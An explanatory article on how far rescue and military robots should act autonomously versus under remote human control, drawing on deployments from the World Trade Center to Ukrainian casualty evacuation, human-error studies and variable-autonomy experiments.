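# How much autonomy robots should have in disaster response and military operations

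## What robot autonomy means and what the dispute is about

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a machine senses, decides and moves without a person directing it. How much autonomy to allow matters most where rescue services and armies use robots in place of people, such as in collapsed buildings, burning warehouses, damaged reactors and battlefields. Some people argue that the best robots for these places are cheap enough to lose and controlled by a person. Others argue that robots should do more by themselves, because signals drop out, trained operators are scarce and people make mistakes.

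On 24 June 2026, two earthquakes struck Venezuela and killed more than 5,000 people. Robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University brought snake-shaped robots to search collapsed buildings for survivors, as Gouin-Peyrot reported in *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (2026). The robots carry cameras and fit into gaps that rescuers cannot enter, and people control them remotely. A Serbian account, *Kako su robotske zmije tražile preživele u Venezueli* (2026), compared them to the machines surgeons use to operate through small incisions.

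When one of these robots reaches a gap in the rubble, a person or software has to decide where it goes and where its camera points. They also have to judge whether a grey shape on the screen is a sleeve or a strip of insulation, and whether to push on, back out or call for the diggers. In Venezuela, the operators made these decisions. Software could take over any one of them and leave the rest to the operators.

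### Autonomy by function

Autonomy belongs to a robot's individual functions, not to the whole machine. A drone may hold its height by itself while a person chooses every target, so calling it "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" is not very informative. *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes SANDO, a navigation system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SANDO plans a safe flight corridor around the possible future movements of obstacles and needs no map made beforehand. It automates collision avoidance, but a person still has to choose the building and look at the pictures.

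The standard way of separating these functions comes from general research on automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. For the snake robot, acquiring information means pointing the camera, analysing it means telling a sleeve from insulation, deciding means choosing whether to push on or back out, and carrying out the decision means bending the joints so that the robot crawls forward. Each class can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one machine can have a different level of automation in each. If software coordinates the snake robot's joints and a person does everything else, the robot's movement is highly automated but little else is.

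Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a test for how far to automate. Designers should first consider the effect on the operator, because automation changes the operator's work and can add coordination tasks rather than only removing work. They should then weigh how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions could cause. Detecting puddles and detecting people may look like similar functions to an engineer, but mistaking a puddle for dry floor may destroy a robot, while mistaking a person for debris may kill someone.

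Seen this way, the dispute is much narrower. Hardly anyone wants a pilot to keep a drone level by hand. People disagree mostly about whether software should judge what the camera shows, whether a robot should carry on when nobody can contact it, and whether a machine should ever select a person to shoot.

### The modes of control

The vocabulary for dividing control between people and machines comes largely from research on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how performance changes with the degree of automation. The Sheridan-Verplank scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At the sixth, the computer goes ahead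 unless the person stops it in time, and at the tenth the person has no say. If the operator is distracted or the radio fails, the computer will therefore not carry out the action at level five, but it will at level six.

A single scale of this kind assigns a whole system to one level, and it implies that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. The four-function model of 2000 addresses the first problem by giving each function its own scale.

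Engineers who build robots for rough ground use a shorter list of modes. An operator, who drives or supervises the robot from a distance, has some part in all but the last. The differences are easiest to see with a ground robot, an uncrewed vehicle that moves on wheels, tracks or legs. Suppose one is on the upper floor of a damaged building, with a hole in the floor between it and the far door.

| Mode | Division of work | At the hole in the floor |
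|---|---|---|
| Remote control (teleoperation) | The operator commands the robot's movements directly, guided by what its cameras and sensors send back | The operator has to notice the hole and steer round it; if the operator drives straight on, the robot falls |
| Safeguarded remote control | The operator drives, but onboard software blocks dangerous moves such as collisions | The robot stops at the edge, and the operator has to find a way round |
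| Shared control | The operator gives the direction or intent, and the robot works out the detailed motion | The operator points to the door, and the robot plots a path past the hole |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot carries out whole tasks by itself while a person watches and can intervene | The operator orders a search of the floor and steps in only if something goes wrong |
| Full autonomy | The robot carries out the mission with no person watching or able to intervene | The robot gets across or falls, and people find out afterwards |

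*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, gives a current version of the list. It distinguishes direct, safeguarded and shared-control teleoperation and supervised autonomy, and treats them as points on a continuum that real systems often blend. It leaves out full autonomy because it covers robots that have an operator.

Their account is most useful for distinguishing safeguarded remote control from shared control. Safeguarding software checks each command against the robot's sensor data and blocks dangerous ones. It does not predict where the operator wants to go or offer another route. Whether the operator can force a blocked command through depends on the design. Under shared control, the software produces part of the motion, which creates a new risk that the robot will override a reasonable command. Feng and colleagues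 noted that such conflicts erode the operator's trust and lead the operator to override the robot in return.

Under variable autonomy, control passes between person and robot during a mission. An operator might drive through a cluttered doorway by hand, then let the robot follow the corridor beyond. This differs from shared control, in which the person and the robot control the same movement at the same time. A robot running the same program is supervised while its radio works and fully autonomous if the radio fails and it keeps going, even if nobody chose the change. The distinction between supervised and full autonomy therefore does not depend on the software.

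*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the international standard ISO 8373:2021, which requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy". On a strict reading, this would exclude a machine that an operator controls entirely by joystick, although rescuers and soldiers call such machines robots.

### The case for expendable, steered robots

The argument for keeping a person at the controls of a cheap machine rests on four premises.

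One argument is that losing a robot kills no one. An expendable robot is one whose loss its owners accept in advance, because it is cheap and carries no one. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles City Fire Department finds its robots most valuable for taking crews out of places they might not survive. This is a strong reason to send a robot, whether or not a person steers it. It favours steering only if the sensors and computers that autonomy requires make a robot so expensive that commanders hesitate to risk it.

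The next premise, that a person copes better with what nobody foresaw, does concern steering. Whoever programs a robot has to anticipate, at least in outline, what it will meet, whereas an operator can improvise. In *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* (Demaitre, 2021), Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University, one of the founders of disaster robotics, describes the difficulty: "We don't know how to model what we're looking for." Murphy has also found that rescuers in the first phase of a response almost always want remote presence, the use of a robot to see and act at a distant place in real time. The alternative is a taskable agent, a robot that goes off to do a task and reports back.

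Supporters add that a person who steers the robot can answer for the result. If a robot dislodges a slab onto a survivor or fires into the wrong house, an inquiry can ask the operator what the screen showed and why they made that move. Without an operator, there may be a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held to account. The strength of this argument depends on how much the operator could see and control, since it is hard to fairly blame someone who had a frozen picture and two seconds to act.

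Finally, such machines work now. An incident commander responding to a building collapse tonight needs equipment that crews already know how to use, whatever software may be able to do in five years. Of the four premises, this one is the most likely to become outdated, and for a given function that can happen within a year. It is also not an objection to autonomy that has already been shown to work.

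### The case for more autonomy

Advocates of greater autonomy can agree that it is better to lose a robot than a rescuer or a soldier, but they reject making the robot's every movement depend on a remote operator.

Their most direct complaint is that communication links fail. Concrete and steel weaken radio signals, cables snag, and an enemy can jam the signal. A robot that depends entirely on remote control becomes useless as soon as it loses its link, and it may block the only way in. Some ability to carry on or return on its own would save the robot and perhaps the search.

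Trained operators are also scarce. Under remote control, every moving robot occupies at least one of them, so their number limits how many robots can be used at once, however cheap the robots become. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a summary of an American workshop, lists the reasons Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory gave there for high autonomy: better survivability, one person in control of many machines, less data to transmit, less work for supervisors and more flexible operations. Transmitting less data also helps when communication links are weak. A remote driver needs a continuous picture, while a robot that can finish a task alone may need to send only a short report.

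Human operators also err and tire. Although Murphy insists on human involvement, she told Donaldson in *Professor Robin Murphy*, an interview from early 2025, that pressure, travel, long days and little sleep leave disaster operators with high levels of cognitive fatigue. This is compatible with the claim that people handle surprises better. A person may be the best judge of a strange scene and still, fourteen hours into a shift, drive a robot into a wall that simple software would have avoided. A fair comparison therefore considers each function separately and compares a tired operator with an imperfect machine.

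Lastly, machines react faster than remote operators. A drone that must swerve around falling debris cannot wait to send an image to an operator and receive a command back. This argument for autonomy is strongest when the right response is obvious and the only difficulty is responding in time. It weakens when the situation needs interpreting, because a machine that acts quickly on a misjudgement leaves people less time to correct it.

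None of these arguments alone justifies full autonomy. Failing links justify a robot that can find its way back, and the need for fast reactions justifies automatic avoidance. The shortage of operators justifies the most autonomy, because it calls for robots that complete whole tasks with only occasional attention. But it also weakens the safeguard of human supervision, since an operator who can intervene when watching one robot may not really be supervising most of them when responsible for twenty.

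Murphy's position falls between the two cases. Her team began by assuming that its robots would all be autonomous, but concluded that people and robots have to work together because disasters vary too much for anyone even to simulate the full range of situations. She compares the right relationship to that between a horse and its rider. In the interview with Donaldson, she described a snake robot that finds its own way into a debris pile while the operator can ask it to stop, back up or provide a better view. The robot handles movement and some of the route-finding, while the person does the interpreting and decides what to do next.

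### How rescue and war differ

Rescue and war share many conditions, including rubble, smoke, poor radio communication, and exhausted people. They sometimes also use the same equipment, since armies donate robots to emergency services. But war involves an enemy, and some of the machines used in it are designed to do harm.

Unlike an earthquake, an enemy can jam frequencies, set decoys, capture robots and learn their habits. According to the National Research Council's 2005 summary, early roboticists contended with nature and aspired to complete autonomy, but an intelligent adversary complicates prediction so much that human operators have to stay in control. This is the military form of the argument from the unforeseen. But an enemy's attacks on the radio link are also one of the best reasons for robots that can act without it. An enemy therefore strengthens the case both for and against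 autonomy, which helps explain why the military dispute is so hard to settle.

The intent to harm changes the question more deeply. A rescue robot may injure someone by accident, but an armed robot does so on purpose, and an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Mistakes in identification therefore have different consequences. If search software wrongly reports a survivor, crews lose hours digging, but if it misses one, a person may die, so good search software should lean towards raising the alarm. With a weapon, a false alarm can kill the wrong person. Missing a target can also lead to the deaths of soldiers it threatens, but uncertainty about a target's identity is ordinarily a reason to hold fire.

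Some robots that operate near an enemy are not meant to harm anyone. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* describes machines that help Ukrainian rescuers fight fires and clear rubble after missile and drone attacks, within reach of an enemy who may strike again. The American army's 2004 plans included a two-ton supply vehicle to follow soldiers on foot, as well as armed robotic vehicles of 10 to 15 tons. Jamming threatens all of these machines, but only the armed vehicles raise the question of whether a machine may decide to kill.

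## What an operator gains from remote control and where it fails

### The control loop and its delay

Each movement of a remotely controlled robot, armed or unarmed, depends on a loop that includes a person. The robot's camera records the scene, and a radio or cable link carries the picture to a screen. The operator interprets the picture, chooses a response and moves a joystick. The link carries the command back to the robot, the motors turn, and the camera records the result.

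Supporters of remote control want to keep an operator's judgement between the video and the robot's movements, because a person can notice something odd in the picture and abandon the plan within a second. But a poor picture limits that judgement, and a correct command achieves little if the robot's tracks slip in mud. The operator may also struggle to tell what has failed, since a picture that stops changing may mean either that the robot is stuck or that the video has frozen.

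The loop takes time, and meanwhile the robot continues to follow the previous command. The distance it covers before a correction takes effect is

*d* = *v* × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

where *v* is the robot's speed. The round-trip delay is the time the picture needs to reach the operator plus the time the command needs to get back. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, with a delay of 0.6 seconds and a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, *d* = 1.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.5 metres, and the braking distance comes on top. An operator who first sees a hole in the floor when it is one metre away will drive into it, however skilled they are. Rearranged, the formula gives a speed limit: with the same delays, a robot whose camera reveals hazards only one metre ahead has to stay below one metre per second.

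A reaction time of 0.4 seconds assumes the operator is watching closely. If the operator is talking to a team leader and takes 2 seconds to respond, the 0.6-second link delay brings the total to 2.6 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3.9 metres in that time. Eliminating the link delay would only reduce that to 3 metres.

Delay matters more for fast machines than for slow ones. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that the smallest robots in the first major rescue deployment had a top speed of 0.076 metres per second. With one second of total delay, such a robot moves less than eight centimetres before a correction takes effect. For slow machines in rubble, delay is therefore a weak argument against remote control, and the quality of the operator's picture matters far more. For a fast drone or a supply truck, delay may be enough to rule out remote control.

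### The World Trade Center, 2001

That first deployment followed the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a newly formed group of roboticists, responded within six hours. Robin Murphy led one of its four teams, so she writes as a participant, though her account draws on an analysis of the robots' video.

The teams brought many robots but used only three models on the rubble pile during the rescue phase, which lasted until 21 September. Two were shoebox-sized tracked machines that Inuktun made for inspecting pipes and ducts, the micro-Tracs and the shape-changing micro-VGTV. They weighed 4.5 kilograms and received power and commands through a cable. The third was the Solem, a 15-kilogram tracked vehicle designed for bomb disposal, which communicated by radio and could reach 0.5 metres per second. The choice of robots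 depended largely on transport, because rescue teams travelled to the site by commercial bus and left behind any robot that did not fit in the luggage bay or on a seat.

The robots were also useful because they were small enough to see inside places that neither people nor dogs could enter. Most of the voids, the gaps inside the rubble, were less than a metre wide, and many were the insides of hollow steel beams measuring 0.3 by 0.6 metres. A camera on a pole could see about 2 metres into them, and several such cameras melted in the first hours. The robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres in. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) gives a smaller advantage of two to three times the reach of a pole camera. The same web page lists the reach of existing probe cameras as about 6 metres, which may explain the difference.

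Rescuers called the robots out eight times in this phase and used them on four of those shifts to examine eight voids. The robots found several sets of human remains but no survivors. One robot descended from street level into a boiler room, and the void looked promising enough that rescuers shored it up and went in themselves. The average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds. On one twelve-hour shift, a team searched for only 13 minutes, mostly because the pile was too dangerous to approach. Faster driving, by a person or by software, would have saved little of that shift.

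Operators controlled every robot remotely, so the deployment doesn't show that remote control works better than autonomy. The Inuktun machines and the Solem had no interface for a computer to steer them. The Packbot, a larger robot that rescue teams rejected as an obvious prototype, had an onboard computer but no software for autonomous control. An earlier version could turn itself upright and had run programs that flagged skin colour, heat and movement for the operator, but the newer model could not run those programs.

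Murphy nonetheless concluded in 2004 that autonomous control was unrealistic and undesirable in the near term. Robots often could not go around the dense, three-dimensional clutter, and range sensors small enough for these robots were not available. Rescue workers also did not trust full autonomy and would not accept it. Better sensors and software can overcome the technical obstacles, and a record of reliable performance might overcome the distrust. Her next argument, about what rescuers use robots for, has held up longer.

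### Remote presence and the taskable agent

Before 2001, researchers regarded remote presence as a stopgap until someone wrote the programs that would turn every rescue robot into a taskable agent. CRASAR describes overturning this view as probably the most significant discovery of the 2001 deployment. It now prefers remote presence for almost every response task, including those performed by aerial and marine robots.

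Someone has to specify a taskable agent's task before sending it out, but in a collapse, what the robot sees on the way often changes the task. A structural specialist watching the screen may spot a gap to the left that leads further down, or a patch of colour in the grey dust that could be a person's clothing. With a live picture, the team can ask the operator to stop and look. If the robot reports only when it returns, the team learns about the gap minutes later and has to send it back in, and the rubble may have shifted by then.

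Construction engineers and medics also need to see what the robot sees. As Murphy told Donaldson, freeing a survivor takes ten hours on average, so the engineers need the robot's view early to plan the extrication. Suddenly releasing a crushed limb can cause fatal shock and kidney failure, so the medics have to prepare the right drugs in advance. If the robot returned only the survivor's location, much of this planning would not get done.

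Murphy concluded in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* that no advance in autonomy would eliminate the human from such missions. That follows if the purpose of the mission is for a person to see, but it doesn't mean the person has to drive the robot, as Murphy's own comparison with a horse and rider shows. The argument from remote presence therefore rules out full autonomy for these searches, and any mode in which the robot disappears until it has finished, but it allows shared control.

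Some rescue tasks also suit a taskable agent. To map a flooded town, a drone flies in parallel lines taking overlapping photographs, and nobody needs to see them until software has joined them into a map. In Florida's hurricane responses, pilots typically fly by hand for the first few days to check particular bridges and roads, then turn to automated mapping. The preference for remote presence is strongest when a surprise would change what people do within minutes.

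### From Surfside to a German chemical plant

Little had changed twenty years after New York. When part of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in June 2021, the manufacturer FLIR sent two robots and an employee. Demaitre mentions no automated function on either robot. Murphy, who was on standby to assist, asked him why the response to a multistorey collapse was no better operationally than it had been two decades before.

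She gave technical reasons why automated navigation had not replaced remote control. A robot in a collapsed building has to fit through passages 30 to 60 centimetres across, which leave no room for laser scanners. It also loses track of how far it has travelled when it slides on wet gravel, so the usual methods of mapping a space while moving through it fail. She said that remote control is also harder in these passages, where the operator is "looking through a straw" and cannot turn the robot round.

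*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark et al., 2026) describes an emergency at a German chemical plant in which the operators had wanted more automation than they could use. In November 2024, two weeks after a fire at the plant, workers discovered a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. The plant stopped production and kept everyone about 200 metres away. To make the gas safe, a person or machine had to turn a valve beside the reactor by at least 45 degrees to let in an inert gas, but turning the valve might itself set off an explosion.

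The task force chose a Telemax Hybrid, a tracked robot with an arm, because it was compact enough for people to carry up the narrow stairwell. The team rehearsed on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot could reach it only by rearing up, with some risk that it would tip over. The plant's locksmiths therefore built an extension for the arm, with a loop of wire rope at its tip. The loop didn't need the exact positioning that a rigid gripper would have, so it could work despite the inaccuracy of remote control. Yellow tape made the tip visible in the dim light.

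The operators steered the vehicle and its arm by remote control throughout the mission, using three cameras and a diagram of the robot's joints. Two people gave them help that might have been automated. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the pictures, identified the right reactor and helped to pick out the valve, and a drone pilot outside the building filmed a flowmeter to confirm that the gas was moving. The operators took about ten minutes to reach the valve, although the distance was short, and opened it successfully.

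The team owned a module with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software for mapping and assisted driving, but left it behind. The module needed a Wi-Fi connection that nobody could set up over that distance in time, and its housing would not have withstood the corrosive air. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that driving automatically to chosen points would have been particularly useful, because the team already knew where the reactor stood. Collision avoidance and warnings of instability would also have helped the operators, who had to proceed with extreme caution.

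The deployment does not show how much time software would have saved, because nobody drove the route both by hand and with the software. Part of the ten minutes may be due to sensible fear of jolting an explosive reactor, which would have slowed an automated robot too. The paper also acknowledges that research software cannot guarantee reliable operation, a serious drawback where one wrong movement could destroy a building. But the case does weaken the inference, which supporters of remote control sometimes draw, that rescuers who steer their robots by hand prefer to do so.

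### The narrow view and the second operator

The German operators had a colleague beside them who knew the plant. An operator who drives and searches alone does much worse because of the picture on the screen.

A camera a few centimetres above the ground shows a building from an angle few people have seen, even when the building is intact. Murphy reports that operators in New York could not judge depth and had no peripheral vision, so robots often caught on obstacles just outside the frame. The robots also sank into drifts of paper, and on average something blocked the camera for 18 per cent of each run. In *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) attribute the difficulty of remote driving to poor awareness of the robot's surroundings, and they propose a display that combines the video with a map and the robot's position on it. This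 helps where a map exists, but there is usually no map of fresh rubble.

Driving a robot by its camera view takes so much attention that the operator has little left for searching the image. In exercises before 2001, in buildings awaiting demolition, Murphy's student Jenn Casper found that operators could drive past a victim directly in front of the robot. In New York, one robot's camera showed three sets of remains in a single view. Exhausted members of several task forces watched the pictures repeatedly and identified only one, a torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they later reviewed the tape.

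One remedy is to add a second person. CRASAR compares this to driving in a strange town with a passenger who reads the house numbers. Murphy cites an experimental result that two responders using one robot to find a victim perform nine times better than one. CRASAR gives the same figure and credits it to the doctoral research of Jennifer Burke, a psychologist who worked with Murphy.

Burke's dissertation, *RSVP* (2006), supports a narrower claim. Fifty trained search-and-rescue personnel worked in 25 pairs at exercises in California and New Jersey, using a robot to look for mannequins in a rubble pile. Burke varied whether the partners shared the robot's view and whether they sat together or apart. Sharing the view predicted how many mannequins a pair found, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while sitting together made no significant difference. Differences between the two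 sites complicated the results. The experiment did not compare pairs with individuals, so it cannot by itself yield the factor of nine.

It is easier to believe that a second person helps at all. In an earlier field study, *Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, 2004), five robot operators turned to their teammates when they struggled to understand where the robot was and what it was showing them. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a task for a team. Five operators are too few to measure the benefit, but their behaviour matches what happened in New York and Germany.

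The second operator adds to the number of people remote control requires. At the World Trade Center, another person had to handle the cable or safety rope, and often used it to help the robot over obstacles. Needing two or three trained people for each robot places a heavy demand on a rescue team, and is the opposite of what advocates of one person supervising many robots hope for.

Software could also free the operator's attention by taking over the driving, which would make the human the passenger in CRASAR's analogy. *I call shotgun!* (2004) tested this idea on novices and reported better performance when the robot drove with the person's support than when the person drove with the robot's support. The best results came when people concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions.

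### How often operators make mistakes

Analysts counted operators' errors in the New York videos. Operators spent about 10 per cent of the time on Inuktun runs adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera automatically cancelled the effect. They told the researchers that they were trying anything to get a better view. For another 8.9 per cent of an average run, the robot was either stuck on top of a piece of rubble or in the wrong shape for the terrain. There was one collision for every four runs. Murphy attributes most such errors to poor interfaces and the limits of human perception, which operators cannot overcome by trying harder.

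Murphy attributes over 50 per cent of robot failures in later disasters to human error. This figure covers only the deployments that went wrong, and most went well, so it does not mean that operators fail half the time. Nor is it direct evidence for autonomy, because many of the mistakes involved setting up automatic functions.

Human mistakes in setup or planning can disrupt a drone mission even when software does the steering, as two deployments in 2018 illustrate. At the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, a drone crew had to fly the same automated mapping mission three times because the drone did not record its images correctly on the first two. The team suspected that a tired member had missed a step in setting up the software or transferring the data. After Hurricane Michael in Florida, two squads programmed mapping flights whose areas overlapped, and both drones arrived in the overlap at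 the same height at the same time. One squad prevented a crash by seeing the other aircraft and breaking off.

The most detailed count of human errors comes from the response to Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined the logs of 34 missions flown over four days by squads from fourteen agencies and institutions. All the pilots were experienced. A mission counted as successful only if the squad delivered usable images in the requested form and on time, so a mislabelled file was an error even if the flight was perfect.

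By that standard, the logs contain 51 human errors. Four missions failed, 27 had delays or poorer results, and three had no errors. Some squads flew the drone by hand, and others used software that flew it and triggered its camera. Three missions used both methods, so the table counts them twice and its total is 37.

| | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 20 | 17 |
| Human errors | 26 | 25 |
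| Errors in following procedures | 22 | 13 |
| Errors in configuring or controlling the drone | 4 | 12 |
| Errors that made a mission fail | 3 | 2 |

Autonomous flights averaged 1.3 errors per mission and manual flights about 1.5, a difference too small to favour either. But manual pilots made more mistakes with the drone itself, though usually in its settings. On ten missions they failed to record a file showing where the drone had flown. Almost all the procedural errors, in both kinds of flight, were in handling the data after landing. Only three of the 51 errors arose during the flight.

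Three autonomous missions failed because a software bug pointed the camera in the wrong direction after take-off. The drones flew the correct paths and took pictures at the correct intervals, but every picture was useless. The pilots' screens showed the horizon instead of the ground, but the pilots did not notice. Each time, the team lost a day over an area of intense interest to the commanders. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the pilots trusted the automation too much, assuming that everything worked because the navigation did. A fourth mission failed because a squad flying by hand forgot to switch on recording and then missed the omission when checking the data.

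The study recorded problems with the files but little of what happened in the air, because two of its authors managed the incoming data and detected most of the errors themselves. The count would leave out a pilot who nearly hit a power line but delivered good pictures. Commanders also chose the flying method to suit the task, so the two columns compare different jobs and cannot show whether software flies better or worse than people. The logs do show that pilots supervising a machine can miss a fault in plain view, much as pilots driving one can miss a victim.

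### The Birmingham experiment

A fair comparison of control methods requires the same people to do the same job with each one. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) at the University of Birmingham had 24 people drive a simulated wheeled robot through a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres and back, and obtained usable data from 23. Each participant completed the course three times, using a different control method each time, and the order of the methods varied. In one run they used only a joystick. In another they could only click on destinations on a map, and the robot planned and drove the route. The researchers called this autonomy, although it is closer to shared control. In the remaining run they could switch between the two methods at any time, which is a form of variable autonomy.

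In one part of the maze, the researchers impaired the robot's navigation by adding noise to its laser scanner. In another, they had the participants judge whether pairs of rotated three-dimensional shapes were identical, and told them to prioritize this task over driving. This simulated the interruptions of a real rescue, such as a team leader asking for a report.

| Average result | Joystick only | Destinations only | Switching |
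|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Perceived workload (lower is easier) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Switching between joystick control and automated driving was fastest and had about as few collisions as automated driving alone. Most of the collisions under joystick control happened while participants tried to drive and compare shapes at once. When they could switch, they could hand over the driving when the shapes appeared and take it back when the noise confused the robot.

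Which of the other two methods is better depends on the time penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 10 seconds, the joystick beats automated driving. The two are equal when 429.6 + 2.43*p* = 483.9 + 0.61*p*, which gives a penalty *p* of about 30 seconds, and automated driving wins at any higher penalty. The penalty should reflect the setting, since a bump against an office wall may do no damage but a bump against a shock-sensitive reactor could destroy the building. Switching beats both methods at any penalty because it has the lowest average time and the fewest collisions on average.

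These results came from a flat maze with a complete map, and most participants were used to driving, video games or robots. The test also put each difficulty in a separate place, so whenever the robot or the operator had trouble, the other could take over. In a real collapse, dust may block the laser scanner just when the operator is busiest. Murphy's complaint to Demaitre about robotics competitions, that a largely intact structure differs from a collapsed one, also applies here.

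*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes a somewhat more realistic experiment. Twelve people steered a real robot through a corridor and offices, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented living and dead victims. An unexpected box narrowed a doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office. Participants who could switch modes took 327.9 seconds on average, compared with 366.3 seconds with the joystick alone, and found the work easier. Collisions were too rare to compare.

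In another version, the software could also switch modes whenever the robot seemed to make poor progress. This had worked well in an earlier simulated test. With the real robot, the task took 349.5 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either alternative. Some participants drove closer to a sign to read it or manoeuvred around the box. Because the software measured progress against its own planned route, it treated these detours as failures and took over, and the participants then took control back. Control switched about 15 times per run, compared with nine when only the person could switch.

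Operators made the detours because they saw something interesting and went to look, which is what rescuers want remote presence for. The software could not tell a curious operator from a struggling one. Until it can, the decision to switch seems better left with the operator, although an overwhelmed operator may not think to hand over control.

### What safeguards can and cannot prevent

Safeguarded remote control avoids this struggle by limiting the software to blocking dangerous moves. The operator still steers with the joystick and can send the robot to look at anything.

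The main advantage is that the blocking takes place on the robot, so it doesn't depend on the speed of the link or the operator's attention. In the earlier example, the robot travelled 1.5 metres before the operator's correction took effect. If an onboard program needs 0.1 seconds to detect the obstacle and cut the motors, the robot travels 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.15 metres before it begins to brake.

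In the Birmingham experiment, the joystick scored 34.7 seconds worse than switching, with collision penalties included. If safeguards had prevented every joystick collision without slowing anyone down, the joystick's score would have fallen from 453.9 to 429.6 seconds, closing about 70 per cent of that gap. The real gain would be smaller, because a blocked robot stands still until the operator finds another way. Still, this rough estimate suggests that much of the joystick's disadvantage in that experiment came from errors that simple software can catch.

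The safeguard is harder to build for use in rubble. It needs sensors that cover the robot's sides, top and underside, and the robots of 2001 had no room for them. It also needs a definition of dangerous contact, because a robot that climbs over debris touches obstacles all the time. The robot in the German plant had to hook and pull a valve on a reactor that might explode, and software that treated every touch as a collision would have stopped the mission. For such work the operator needs a way to override the safeguard, but protection then depends on the operator's judgement again.

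Wrongly set safeguards can also obstruct people. At Kilauea, one drone hovered but would not climb to its working height or take pictures. The pilot eventually discovered that an altitude limit, reasonable for an earlier flight on the American mainland, was still in force. Murphy links the oversight to lack of sleep.

Collision avoidance would have prevented none of the errors that made drone missions fail after Hurricane Ian, such as pointing the camera at the horizon or forgetting to press record. Simple software checks could catch these two errors by comparing the camera's angle with the one the mission requires and by blocking takeoff while recording is off. Murphy and colleagues argue that this kind of help, with configuring the drone, remembering the mission's requirements and solving problems, may be more useful in practice than making the aircraft fly more autonomously.

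## What is saved when a robot is lost instead of a person

The main argument for expendable robots is that losing one kills no one. The number of lives this saves depends mainly on how often trips into danger fail.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a trip succeeds with probability *q*, that each failed trip costs one robot, and that the commander keeps sending robots until one gets through. Call the expected number of lost robots *L*. With probability *q* the first robot succeeds and the loss is zero. With probability 1 − *q* it fails, and the commander is back at the start with one robot fewer. Therefore

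*L* = (1 − *q*) × (1 + *L*), which gives *L* = (1 − *q*)/*q*

If a crew of *k* people went each time instead, and each member had a probability *f* of dying on a failed trip, the expected number of deaths would be

*k* × *f* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

If each trip has a *q* = 1/7 chance of success, the commander should expect to lose (6/7)/(1/7) = 6 robots before one succeeds. If crews of four made the trips instead, and each member had an even chance of dying on a failed trip, the expected number of deaths would be 4 × 0.5 × 6 = 12.

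In practice, hardly any commander would send a seventh crew after losing six. A commander who stopped after one failure could expect about 1.7 deaths (4 × 0.5 × 6/7) but would rescue the casualty only one time in seven. Sending up to seven robots raises the chance of rescue to 1 − (6/7)⁷, or about 66 per cent. Robots therefore save some rescuers who would have died in the attempt, and some casualties for whom nobody would have made another attempt.

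The calculation also assumes that a crew fails as often as a robot. People who can see the ground and pull a vehicle out of a ditch might succeed half the time, which would cut the expected deaths from twelve to two. The value of *f* is also a guess. *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a case in which crews kept trying to reach one casualty. A drone hit an M113 armoured vehicle on its way to him and killed the driver, and six more soldiers were injured on later missions. These losses were terrible, but they were well short of twelve deaths.

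### What one rescue can establish

The figure of one in seven comes from a rescue that Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion reported in November 2025. A badly wounded soldier had spent 33 days behind Russian lines with a tourniquet on. According to the battalion's account in Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued*, six ground robots tried to reach him and ended up destroyed or out of action before a seventh brought him back.

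That robot, a wheeled model called the MAUL, covered 64 kilometres in 5 hours 58 minutes. On the way out it hit an anti-personnel mine, and it drove 37 kilometres with a damaged wheel. A drone also dropped a munition on it, but the armoured capsule protected the soldier, as Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (2025). Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, concedes that the operation looks disastrous in terms of attrition, but considers it justified when the alternative was sending rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground.

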